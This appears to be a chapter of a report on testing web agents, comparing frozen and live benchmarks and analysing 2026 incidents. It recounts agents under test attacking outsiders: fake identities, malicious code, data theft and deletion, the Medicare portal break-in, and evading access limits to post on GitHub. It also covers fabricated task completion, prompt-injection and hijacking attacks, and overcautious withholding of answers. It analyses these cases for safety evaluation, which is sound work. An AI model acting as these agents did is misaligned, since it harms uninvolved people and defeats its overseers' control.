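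### The same agents on frozen and live tests

To measure what freezing does to scores, a researcher would run the same agents on the same questions in both settings. The available comparisons are looser. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, studied whether agents do better when software hides their older search results from them. They tested four of their models on the stored documents of BrowseComp-Plus and on three benchmarks that use live search. These are the scores without any hiding:

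| Model | BrowseComp-Plus (frozen) | GAIA (live) | xBench-DeepSearch (live) | BrowseComp-ZH (live) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 48.1% | 53.4% | 66.0% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.9% | 50.5% | 63.0% | 31.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 79.4% | 72.8% | 70.0% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.5% | 83.5% | 89.0% | 73.4% |

GPT-OSS-120B scores almost the same as DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the frozen test but trails it by 11, 19 and 36 points on the live ones. A tester who had seen only the frozen result would have missed this large gap. The live web may not be the reason for the gap, because the questions differ too. BrowseComp-ZH is in Chinese, which probably favors a model from a Chinese developer.

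Another rough comparison uses related questions. In the blocking experiment by Pang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 70.8% on BrowseComp with live search and known leaks blocked, about 10 points below its score in Zhang's table. The live web could be harder to search than a collection in which one document in twenty is evidence. The 830 frozen questions could also be easier than the full set, because they include only those for which o3 and the annotators found evidence. The two teams also used different software to run the model.

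Changing the search tool alone can produce differences larger than any of these gaps except the one on BrowseComp-ZH. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B scored 32.7% with BM25 and 63.3% with a search model designed for agents on the same BrowseComp-Plus documents. A study would therefore have to match search quality as well as questions, or it might mistake the effect of a better search engine for an effect of the live web.

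### Designs between frozen and live

Researchers can make a frozen test more realistic by using a larger document collection that nobody built around the questions. In *CMASS*, Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026) used ClimbMix, which contains 553 million documents that Nvidia assembled for training language models. They took questions from BrowseComp-Plus and three other benchmarks and had language models search ClimbMix for documents supporting every clue. Other models looked for rival answers, and a person reviewed the findings. When a clue had no support, the team revised or dropped the question.

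The resulting set has 423 questions, 243 of them unchanged. It includes only 80 of the 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions, and the team had to alter more than half of those. A tester who stops choosing the documents therefore loses most of her hard questions, but the search becomes much more demanding, and a university can still store the 559-gigabyte index.

Knowledge from training remains a problem. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol answered 85.0% of the 80 BrowseComp-Plus questions with search and 52.5% with no tools at all. On questions from HotpotQA, an older benchmark, search raised its score only from 89.7% to 94.6%. The design may be partly responsible, since models are likely to know facts that appear in a collection made for training. The collection could also contain leaks despite its independence, because HotpotQA has been public since 2018 and its questions could appear in some of the 553 million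 documents.

Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues can check whether a correct answer came from searching, because they know which documents support each step of the reasoning. On the BrowseComp-Plus questions, GPT-6.1 Sol retrieved support for 75.5% of the steps, less than its accuracy would suggest, so it presumably filled some gaps from memory. The team publishes the supporting documents for each question but withholds the list of steps and which documents support each one, so that developers can't tune their agents to this information. The team will use it to score runs that others submit.

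Recorded replay, as in WebArxiv, preserves the look of a real site but works best when the tester can predict what agents will open. If an agent types a query that nobody ran during the recording, the replay may have no results page to show. Date filters leave the whole search engine available, but El Lahib and colleagues found with forecasting questions that they let through pages that have changed since their stated date.

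A tester can also stay on the live web but keep the questions private, so nobody can post copies of the answer key. Partial restrictions didn't protect Humanity's Last Exam, but a test that only its owner runs should be safer. However, outsiders can't check a private test's grader, and WebVoyager shows that graders need checking. An agent that pastes a private question into a search engine also sends it to an outside company. And a secret task built from a public software bug still has a public fix, because keeping the task secret doesn't hide its source material.

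Newly written questions have no copies online when the tester first uses them. If they concern recent events, older models can't have learned the answers in training either. But the questions age fast, and each new set may be easier or harder than the last. To tell whether agents have improved since the previous set, the tester has to run the old agents on the new questions, and on the live web those agents will find different pages than they did before.

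Testers can combine these designs by comparing agents under equal conditions on a frozen collection, then running a smaller set of new questions on the live web to see whether the ranking holds. If the rankings differ greatly, testers would need to investigate, because the cause could be leaks, the search engine or a real difference in how well the agents handle unfamiliar pages.

### Local and live search in training

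Developers must also choose between live search and a stored collection when they train search agents. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier projects of both kinds. One project, OpenResearcher, gives its agent tools for searching, opening and scanning documents in a stored collection. Because the documents don't change, other researchers can reproduce the recorded runs that serve as training examples.

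Cost is another reason to train locally. Chen and colleagues list high cost among the drawbacks of commercial search services, and training could require many searches. GPT-5 made about 22 searches per question on BrowseComp-Plus. At that rate, eight attempts at each of 10,000 training questions would take more than 1.7 million searches. The quality of commercial services also varies, so the same behavior could earn a reward one day and not the next.

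Agents trained locally may have trouble elsewhere. Chen and colleagues leave open whether an agent trained with one kind of search tool can adapt to another. Ishmam and Marino's results suggest that training on several versions of a site helps. People refined a plan for each training task on one version, and a stronger agent then carried out the plan on all six versions. Two small models learned from recordings of those runs, which included the stronger agent's reasoning and notes. Success rates rose from 20.4% to 37.7% for Qwen-3 4B and from 0.7% to 27.0% for Llama-3.1 8B. Some of that gain comes from learning the tasks themselves rather than from seeing several layouts.

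Exploits matter more in training than in testing, because training reinforces whatever earns the reward. In a frozen snapshot, a leaked answer is available at every attempt, so an agent has many chances to learn to look for it, but the developer can delete it permanently. On the live web, new leaks can appear during training, as they could for the *Avalon-M1* agents that fetched fixes from GitHub. A developer who trains agents on live pages therefore has to keep auditing the logs throughout training.

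## Incidents in which agents under test reached outside people and systems

Looking up a leaked answer only spoils a score, but during 2026 the UK's AISI and four AI developers reported tests in which agents had acted against uninvolved people and companies. All of these were cybersecurity tests, so breaking into a computer was part of the task and became an exploit only when the agent chose the wrong target.

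### The UK runs of July 2026

Between 25 and 28 July, UK AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models to compare a new cyber range (a simulated network that resembles a real organization's) with an older one. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of those runs, or 8%. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

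To measure the most the models could do, AISI had turned on internet access and turned off the developers' classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous behavior. Both settings were standard in its cyber tests.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several online identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent files and messages to other people to persuade them to run malicious code. One member of the public suspected the code was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment built for that purpose. The whole episode lasted 34.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*.

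AISI found no resulting harm, although some of the actions had a limited effect outside the test. It says that several cases came close to causing harm, and that avoiding it depended on people being careful, because no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

The overall rate was 8%, but it varied widely between models. Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of their 44 combined runs.

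Even these figures are hard to interpret, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with accounts that later agents found and used. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single line of activity by one agent. AISI later had to ask GitHub to help remove the messages and accounts.

### What the institute had expected

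UK AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and hadn't anticipated that they would use it against people. It also didn't tell the agents how far they could use the internet or whether they could deceive anyone, because such instructions had not seemed necessary for models that their developers had trained to behave well. UK AISI says it had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as the models improved.

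The task may have led agents to reach outside the test. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt made the agent believe that no solution existed within the rules. This would fit the finding in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* that models take more shortcuts when honest work gets harder. But it can't explain every case, because in some runs the agent reached outside even when it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

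The institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. The unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general network monitoring, and AISI had no system for monitoring the agents' actions in real time.

### Tests that only appeared to be closed

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face's production systems. Anthropic responded by searching its own logs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models gained access to the systems of three outside organizations across six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed.

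Irregular, a security company that tests models for several developers, had built the environments. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access. But a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, and neither knew. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident that had happened in January, in another of Irregular's tests.

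Eastern Eye's *After Anthropic and OpenAI, Meta says its AI hacked another company's system* reports that OpenAI and Meta confirmed similar cases in early August. Google followed in September, after a Wall Street Journal article. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* describes the Google cases, which date from May.

| Model | Who was affected | What the model did about signs that the target was real |
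|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One company, in four runs; the model took data and deleted records | Recognized that the company was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that ran its malicious software, one of them at a security company | Decided it was in a simulation and carried on |
| Anthropic's internal research model | One company | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |
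| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Outside organizations | Broke in after it was unable to abort its task |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The owner of a live website | Took the site for part of the test |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | One unnamed organization, whose internal system it altered | Meta hasn't said |
| Google's Gemini | Three companies | Stopped in all three cases, according to Google |

In the Opus 4.7 case, the fictional company that the model had to attack happened to share its name with a real website. When the model had trouble reaching the simulated company, it found the real website and assumed that was the target. In a sealed environment, an invented name can't lead the model to anything outside, so the test's author has no reason to check whether a real site uses it. One of the Gemini cases began the same way. Irregular ran both tests, so the two models may have had the same scenario.

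Mythos 5 damaged a company that had no part in its test. The model uploaded malicious software to a public registry, where it remained for about an hour. Automated systems outside the test downloaded and ran it, including a security company's scanner. The model then used credentials from the scanner to get further into that company's systems.

An exploit can therefore hurt outsiders even if it doesn't improve the agent's score, and the victims may not notice. Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic could reach in July had detected the intrusion.

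### What each kind of test shows about sandboxes

The UK sandbox worked as its builders intended, and no agent broke out of it or attacked the institute's own systems. But a sandbox with a permitted internet connection protects only the tester's side of the connection. The maintainer was on the other side, and each agent could choose whether to approach them. Hardening the cyber range further would not have changed this, because the maintainer was outside it.

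In Irregular's tests, the testers wrongly believed that the sandbox was closed, and they based other decisions on that belief. They ran the models without the usual filters, didn't say which systems were off limits, and didn't watch the logs in real time. Each choice would be fairly safe in a sealed environment. Telling the models that they had no internet access made matters worse, because it gave them a reason to treat every machine they could reach as part of the test. Anthropic thinks a prompt specifying which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

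Knowing that the connection is open helps a tester in one respect, because it gives her a reason to ask what the agent might do with it. AISI knew the connection was open but did not ask that question in time.

Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as planned. These incidents show that somebody has to check the isolation separately, for instance by testing every route to the internet before the first run. They don't show that isolation itself is ineffective. Reading logs for exploits inside the environment is a poor substitute for this check, because the agent has already reached an outside address by the time it appears in the log.

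Hacking tests can usually run without the live web, as Irregular's were meant to, but tests of web research need it, so the lighthouse designer's position is closer to that of the UK's AISI. AISI now plans finer control over which parts of the internet its cyber ranges can reach, real-time monitoring that can block actions, and a requirement that staff justify internet access each time. All its other evaluations already had fine-grained network controls.

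### Operational failure or misbehaving models

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning that the models had followed an incorrect prompt rather than pursued goals their developers didn't want. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* instead describes the same events as a model continuing to pursue its goal after its own reasoning had flagged a problem. Mythos 5's run supports this reading. Early on, the model noted that uploading the software would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the date was 2026.

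Anthropic largely accepted the critics' view in September. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they had written. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness about harm.

Anthropic changed its mind partly because of re-runs, in which it restarted the models from points in the original logs with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real hardly affected Mythos 5 until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 responded better, and attacked much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorized the attack. The internal research model had stopped on its own in the real incident, but it kept attacking in most of the re-runs. In July, Anthropic had cited that stop as a reason for cautious optimism. It now says the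 stop may have been luck.

Google's defense also relies on the model having stopped. Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test* reports that Google doesn't consider the behavior misalignment, and that its security executive Heather Adkins said the model stopped before completing the action in all three cases. Three stops are better evidence than one, but only re-runs would show whether Gemini stops reliably. It also stopped late, after it had entered a real company's service and used other companies' credentials to get into more systems, according to the account that Google confirmed.

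Meta blamed its incident on Irregular's configuration. Irregular accepted that the environment was at fault and said the model had neither escaped a sandbox nor carried out a sophisticated attack. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive to ask about Meta's part in the incident, including its containment, its detection of unusual activity and how it decides to reduce a model's safeguards for a test. How sophisticated the attack was has little bearing on who should have prevented it. If a model can use basic methods to reach a third party's system through an open connection, a developer arguably has more reason to check the connection.

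### Simulated repeats of the UK incident

In August, AISI said it couldn't be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. In October it published a follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers restarted the most serious run from a summary of the agent's work up to that point, using another model to simulate every response from the internet. They then added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

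Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs with the full 16 additions, although when the researchers asked it directly, it usually said that attacking would harm a real person. They then added a section telling it not to attack, and it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. For this model, an instruction stopped the attack far more often than evidence about who would be hurt. The result supports AISI's view that the missing instructions contributed to the incident, but three failures in 25 runs are too many for testers to rely on instructions alone.

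Five of the six other models in that comparison also attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person. For three of the five, most or all of this mismatch between answers and actions disappeared when the question was instead whether the maintainer was real, so the result depends somewhat on the question's wording.

The team also ran eight models through 100 invented hacking challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The rate was 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, and zero for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5.

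A low attack rate doesn't always mean restraint. When GPT-5.5, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 held back, their reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles. The other models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. The difficulty of reaching outsiders seems to have kept some models' rates down, so those rates could well rise in an environment where outsiders were easier to reach.

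The models' suspicions could make these figures too high or too low as estimates of real behavior. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it might behave more carefully with real targets. Newer Anthropic models often suspected an alignment test, and might behave less carefully when they don't suspect one.

The choice of scenario matters at least as much. In Anthropic's replication, a challenge with no legitimate solution, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 1% and 0.3% in AISI's tests. The two teams measured somewhat different behavior, but the gap is too large to treat either team's figures as a general rate for these models.

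### Rates, ordinary safeguards and undisclosed cases

The real incidents don't establish a general rate of unsanctioned actions either. Such actions occurred in 8% of the UK AISI runs, while the six runs that Anthropic reported in July were about 0.004% of those it had reviewed. These figures aren't directly comparable, because AISI repeated one difficult challenge with a connection that was certainly open, while Anthropic searched a large and varied collection for runs that might have had access. Calculating a useful rate would require knowing how many runs had an open connection and gave the agent some reason to go outside.

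The Irregular cases also can't count as several independent failures of sandboxing, even though four developers reported them. Irregular said that Meta's incident involved the same environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed. One mistake by a supplier can affect every developer it serves.

None of the incidents shows how the models would have behaved with their ordinary safeguards, because AISI had switched off the filters and Anthropic's models also ran without them. Anthropic later checked its three main incidents against its current products and found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the automatic checks in its coding tool would have blocked two. Anthropic ran this check itself, on cases it already knew about. The incidents also don't establish whether similar things happen outside testing, where nobody has told the agent to attack anything.

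The number of undisclosed incidents is unknown. Anthropic's first search missed the January case, which it found only while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organization. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million of them for a Claude model to review, and the review found no other incidents as severe. Few organizations could afford a search of that size, and developers that don't search won't find incidents to report.

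Some developers also know of incidents and don't disclose them publicly. Irregular told Google about the Gemini cases at the end of July, and The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google felt they didn't require public disclosure. Google informed the three companies, but if it had also disclosed the cases publicly, other testers who used similar environments could have learned from them seven weeks earlier. AISI and Anthropic have agreed to let METR review their incidents, which would give outsiders an account independent of the organizations that ran the tests or built the models.

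## Agents deployed on the open web and the safeguards available

When people use an agent for their own work, there is no test designer whose intention it could violate, and usually no grader. Looking up a published fix spoils a result on SWE-bench Verified, but it is usually what these users want.

A deployment fault is an action that fails the user or wrongs someone else, even if the result looks right. Users can let an agent copy an answer, but they can't authorize it to enter someone else's computer or waste a stranger's time.

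### One purchase, as a test and as an errand

Suppose a school librarian asks an agent to buy 30 copies of a novel for at most $300, delivered by Friday. A test designer has written the same task for a set of imitation shops to test whether agents can compare prices and delivery times.

An agent buying 30 copies of a book for a librarian finds a teacher's blog post that names the cheapest shop with enough stock. In a test, using the post is an exploit because the agent skips comparing the shops itself. The librarian is happy with the shortcut as long as the post is right. But the post lists a price of $9 a copy, or $270 in total, and at checkout the price is $11, or $330 in total. The agent can use the post's answer, but it still has to check that answer before buying.

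Other things it might do are faults in both settings:

- The payment page times out, and the agent reports that the books are on their way. This is fabricated completion, and the librarian finds out on Friday.
- The agent discovers that changing a number in the shop's web address opens another customer's account, which has a trade discount, and it orders through that account. This is unauthorized access.
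- To be sure of Friday, the agent orders from four shops and cancels three of the orders later. Three shops have packed 90 books for nothing.

In the last two cases the librarian gets her books on time and within budget, so she has no reason to complain and may never learn what the agent did. Customer satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of how often these faults occur. A grader that checks only that 30 books arrive by Friday would also miss these faults, although they harm nobody in imitation shops.

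### The Medicare portal

The incidents in security tests left open whether agents would break into outside systems when nobody had asked them to hack anything. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the national health insurance scheme, Medicare. Its task was to find out how much the Australian government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria.

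OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) places the events "during internal training and evaluation". IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) gives more of the statement, which describes an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release, running without the full safeguards of its public products. A spokesperson quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* called it an internal evaluation. These accounts rule out customer use, but they don't settle whether this run was training the model or testing it. The case shows that an ordinary research question can be enough to start such an incident, but not how often customers' agents cause them.

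Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to the Medicare portal and found that the public reporting interface would pass commands to the server without requiring an account or password. According to OpenAI, the agent ran commands, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patient records.

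Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the agent chose to "scale the fence" after the portal refused it some information. As in the experiments with harder puzzles, the agent took a shortcut after the intended route became difficult.

OpenAI also identified activity at three other agencies. Marles had said those contacts appeared entirely normal and involved only public information. But OpenAI later said its agents had found an exposed access key and used it to query a reporting system at one of the agencies, Victoria's health department. The company says it is unclear how much of the system's information should have been accessible.

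OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. On 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia's inbox for tips from the public, where staff noticed the message almost 36 hours later. OpenAI said in the email that it had no evidence of access to credentials, but contradicted this in a public statement 18 days later. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the break-in without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

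Services Australia's analysts had to confirm the flaw and secure the system, partly overnight, and the government then set up a taskforce, a forensic investigation and a review. Marles called the impact relatively minor, and it apparently was for patients, but the response created work for people who had no part in OpenAI's experiment.

In November, the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised mandatory reporting and a regulator with powers to penalize companies, under legislation planned for 2027. The recommendation was weaker, asking the government to "consider" mandatory reporting, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The review also suggested a possible criminal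 offense for failing to prevent such incidents. The federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Its review covered what the company called billions of training and evaluation runs. If it covered two billion, 100 organizations would be one for every 20 million runs. That rate could understate the risk, because most of those runs may have had no reason or no means to approach an outside system. A more useful figure would be how often an agent that meets a refusal on the live web tries to get around it. That figure would still describe OpenAI's internal agents, not customers' agents, which have different tasks and safeguards.

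### Costly mistakes in simulated customer service

An agent can also harm the person it works for without trying to get around anything. Kirgis and colleagues report that some agents in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard logs used the wrong credit card, and some refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. These were benchmark tasks, so no real customer lost money, and the logs are better evidence of what kinds of mistakes agents can make than of how often businesses will see them.

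Success rates don't measure how much each failure costs. Suppose two agents each handle 1,000 refunds of $200 and fail on 100 of them, so both have a 90% success rate. One fails by passing the customer to a human colleague, which costs the business $5 each time, or $500 in total. The other fails by refunding double, which costs the business $20,000 in total.

A business can write policies to prevent this, such as requiring the agent to ask the customer before it changes a booking. But agents don't always follow them. Kirgis and colleagues cite 2025 research in which web agents violated policies on when they needed a user's input.

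### Pages that redirect the agent

On the web, outsiders can also influence the agent. A language model receives both its user's request and the pages it reads as text, and it can treat a sentence on a page as an instruction. An attack that exploits this is called prompt injection, or agent hijacking when it takes control of the agent's actions.

In the librarian's case, a dishonest seller could use a book's description to tell shopping agents that the school has approved express delivery at $80. The agent reads the description to find the price, takes the seller's claim as part of its instructions, and pays for the delivery with the school's card. The seller doesn't need access to the card because the agent has it. The damage an injected instruction can do therefore depends on what the user has allowed the agent to do.

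In July 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a browser for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI's experts found two new software flaws in the product. The experts combined these flaws with a hijacking attack that worked about 50% of the time, although they had thought at first that the product's design made the flaws useless to an attacker. In some circumstances, an attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in.

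The 50% figure is the success rate of one attack, built by specialists with early access, against a product from 2025. It doesn't measure how well agents resist hijacking in late 2026, or how often they encounter hostile pages. The risk per task is the chance of encountering such a page multiplied by the chance that the attack then works. If agents encountered a hostile page in one task in 10,000 (an invented figure), an attack with a 50% success rate would succeed in one task in 20,000, or 50 times a day for a service that handled a million tasks daily.

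Anyone can publish a new page the day after a particular attack is fixed, which is also why tests on the live web are hard to harden. The incentives are worse with attacks, because an attacker may test many wordings until one works, whereas a person who posts a benchmark's answers usually doesn't care whether agents find them.

Instructions on a web page can lead an agent to break its operator's rules even if whoever wrote them meant no harm. IT Brief New Zealand describes an internal evaluation in which an OpenAI model improved a result on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model quickly. OpenAI had told the model to report its results only in the company's Slack. The contest's public instructions asked entrants to submit their work on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. It spent about an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access,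 then posted the work. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

### What each safeguard can stop

A deployed agent has to reach other people's machines, so its safeguards limit what it can do there or help someone notice when it goes wrong. The table compares six safeguards against the three things a web connection adds.

| Safeguard | Published answers | Outside people and services | Changing pages | Main cost |
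|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | Blocks those on unlisted sites | Blocks contact with unlisted ones | No help on listed sites | Misses unfamiliar sources and sellers |
| Read-only access | No effect | Prevents posts, messages and orders | No effect | The agent can't buy, book or ask |
| Confirmation before irreversible actions | No effect | Stops actions the user recognizes as wrong | The user can see the current price | The user's time, and delays |
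| Spending limit | No effect | Caps the loss from a bad order | Stops an order whose price has risen too far | Blocks some worthwhile purchases |
| Records of sources | Show where an answer came from | Show which sites supplied information | Show when the agent read a page | Storage and reading time |
| Review of logs | Can find copying | Can find misuse, often too late | Can show what the agent saw | Money, delay and privacy |

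An allowlist would keep the librarian's agent away from unknown sellers, including dishonest ones. It would probably not have prevented the Medicare break-in. That agent's task was to find public health statistics, so any allowlist for it would have included the government's statistics portal, and the agent got in through that portal's public interface.

Relay services can also defeat an allowlist, because a list that permits such a service may in effect permit every site the service can open. OpenAI's agents used third-party browsing and download services to retrieve statistics from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, though the statistics appear to have been public.

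Read-only access prevents an agent from placing orders, submitting work to GitHub or leaving clutter on websites for others. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents made roughly 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. This restriction hardly limits research tasks, unless the agent needs to contact someone, such as an archivist.

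A read-only rule is hard to define because reading can involve more than requesting a page. A statistics portal has to accept a query before it can return a table, and the Medicare agent sent its commands through the same interface. A rule that permits only plain page requests would stop the agent from using the portal, while one that permits queries may let through commands disguised as queries. In the Victorian case, the agent retrieved data with somebody else's access key, which a ban on writing wouldn't have prevented.

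**Requiring confirmation before irreversible actions** works well for purchases, because the librarian can tell at a glance that $330 is too much. It works less well for technical tasks, where a user asked to approve "query the Medicare statistics server" would probably say yes. People are also likely to read requests less carefully the more often an agent asks.

The software should enforce the rule, for example by withholding the card number until the user approves. The policy violations that Kirgis and colleagues cite and the GitHub submission are evidence against relying on the model to remember it. Instructing the model can still help, as it did in the UK institute's simulated repeats, but the instructed model's failure rate would be unacceptable in a payment system.

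Asking a model to be cautious can make it less useful. AssistantBench, the test of web errands, tells agents not to guess. Kapoor and colleagues found that some models, such as Claude Opus 4.1, then withheld answers even after finding the information they needed, because they weren't sure it was sufficient.

**Spending limits** are easy to enforce, and they work against both hijacking and honest mistakes because the payment system applies them regardless of why the agent is spending the money. But a limit of $300 per transaction still allows a $270 order on the wrong card, and it allows any number of double refunds on cheap flights unless the business also caps the daily total.

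A limit on time or computing is a blunter version of the same idea. The model in the NanoGPT case needed about an hour to find a way out, so a 30-minute limit might have stopped it, but that limit would also cut off a lot of legitimate work. Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which cybersecurity agents kept improving as their computing budgets grew by orders of magnitude. Agents doing long research tasks may well benefit from larger budgets too.

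For a research task, recording sources may bring the most benefit for the effort of the six safeguards, though it doesn't reduce what the agent can reach. If the agent stores the address, the time and the relevant passage for each figure, the user can see that a price came from a blog post written that morning, or that a spending figure came from an internal file on a government server.

The record of an agent's sources has to come from the browsing software, because an agent that falsely reports completing an order can also make up a source. Agents falsely reported finishing tasks on WebPageBench, which supports keeping independent records of their actions, and the same reasoning applies to their sources. This doesn't show that users would check the records.

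OpenAI found the Medicare break-in by reviewing logs, which is good evidence that log review can uncover faults the victims have missed. The review was slow, and in October the company said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models review about 50 petabytes of data, using around 7,000 graphics processors.

Monitoring agents as they work shortens the delay in warning victims. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time, with an alarm for unintended use of the internet, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The company warned the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, compared with 83 days for the Medicare portal. This comparison rests on only two cases, and part of the improvement comes from OpenAI's decision to notify victims before it has all the facts.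 The second hack also happened despite the monitoring, and an alarm can limit damage only if it can interrupt the agent before its next step.

Like CAISI, Kirgis and colleagues would rather have false alarms than miss a rare, dangerous action. Searching logs that thoroughly is harder with customers' agents, because their logs may contain private letters, medical questions or company plans, and a developer that reads them all gives up some of its customers' privacy to protect outsiders.

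None of the six safeguards does much about injected instructions on a page the agent is allowed to read, but they limit what those instructions can make it do.

### From a frozen test to live use

Kirgis and colleagues describe a chain of inferences between a benchmark score and a decision to deploy. The score has to reflect what the agent can do, the ability has to carry over to real work, and the agent has to use it safely. A well-built frozen test can support the first inference but only partly supports the second, because real sites have pages and obstacles that the snapshot lacks, and real users have standards that the grader doesn't apply. One study they cite found that the projects' own maintainers would have rejected half of the passing solutions on SWE-bench.

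The third inference has the least support. A frozen test has no outsiders for an agent to harm, so even a perfect score doesn't measure how often the agent would harm them on the live web. Rebecca Johnson, an evaluation researcher at the University of Sydney, argues in the Straits Times article *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* that tests should examine agents' methods as well as whether they finish their tasks. In the Medicare case, a grader that checked only the final figure could have marked the run as a success.

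The product may also differ from the agent that took the test. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the model behind a service without notice. In Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said that a security-test incident had happened with reduced safeguards, in conditions that don't reflect ordinary use. A score earned with safeguards off doesn't reflect ordinary use either, since the product might refuse some of the steps the agent took in the test, or ask permission first.

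One response is to widen access in stages. The librarian's agent might begin by recommending a shop. After a few months of logs that show no problems, it could fill the basket and leave payment to her, and later it could pay for small orders without her. Mistakes at the early stages do little harm, and people see how the agent behaves on the sites and tasks it will face.

If an agent completes n independent tasks without an incident, its true incident rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A thousand tasks without an incident are therefore compatible with a rate of 0.3%, which would mean 300 incidents in the next 100,000 tasks. Ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 tasks without an incident, which is feasible for a large company but not for a school.

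An agent's good behavior at one stage may also say little about how it will behave at the next, since an agent that has never had a card number has had no chance to misuse one. Having the agent prepare each order for a person to approve helps, because the log then shows what it would have bought. The early stages should include tasks in which sites refuse access or the intended method fails, because easy tasks give an agent little reason to misbehave.

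The opposing argument is that restrictions remove the reason for having an agent. The librarian could check five familiar shops herself in ten minutes. The agent is most useful when it finds a sixth she has never heard of, and an allowlist rules that out. If she has to approve every step, the agent saves her little work. Some testers accept a similar argument. Axios's source said the sandbox in the security tests had internet access so that evaluators could assess the models' capabilities realistically.

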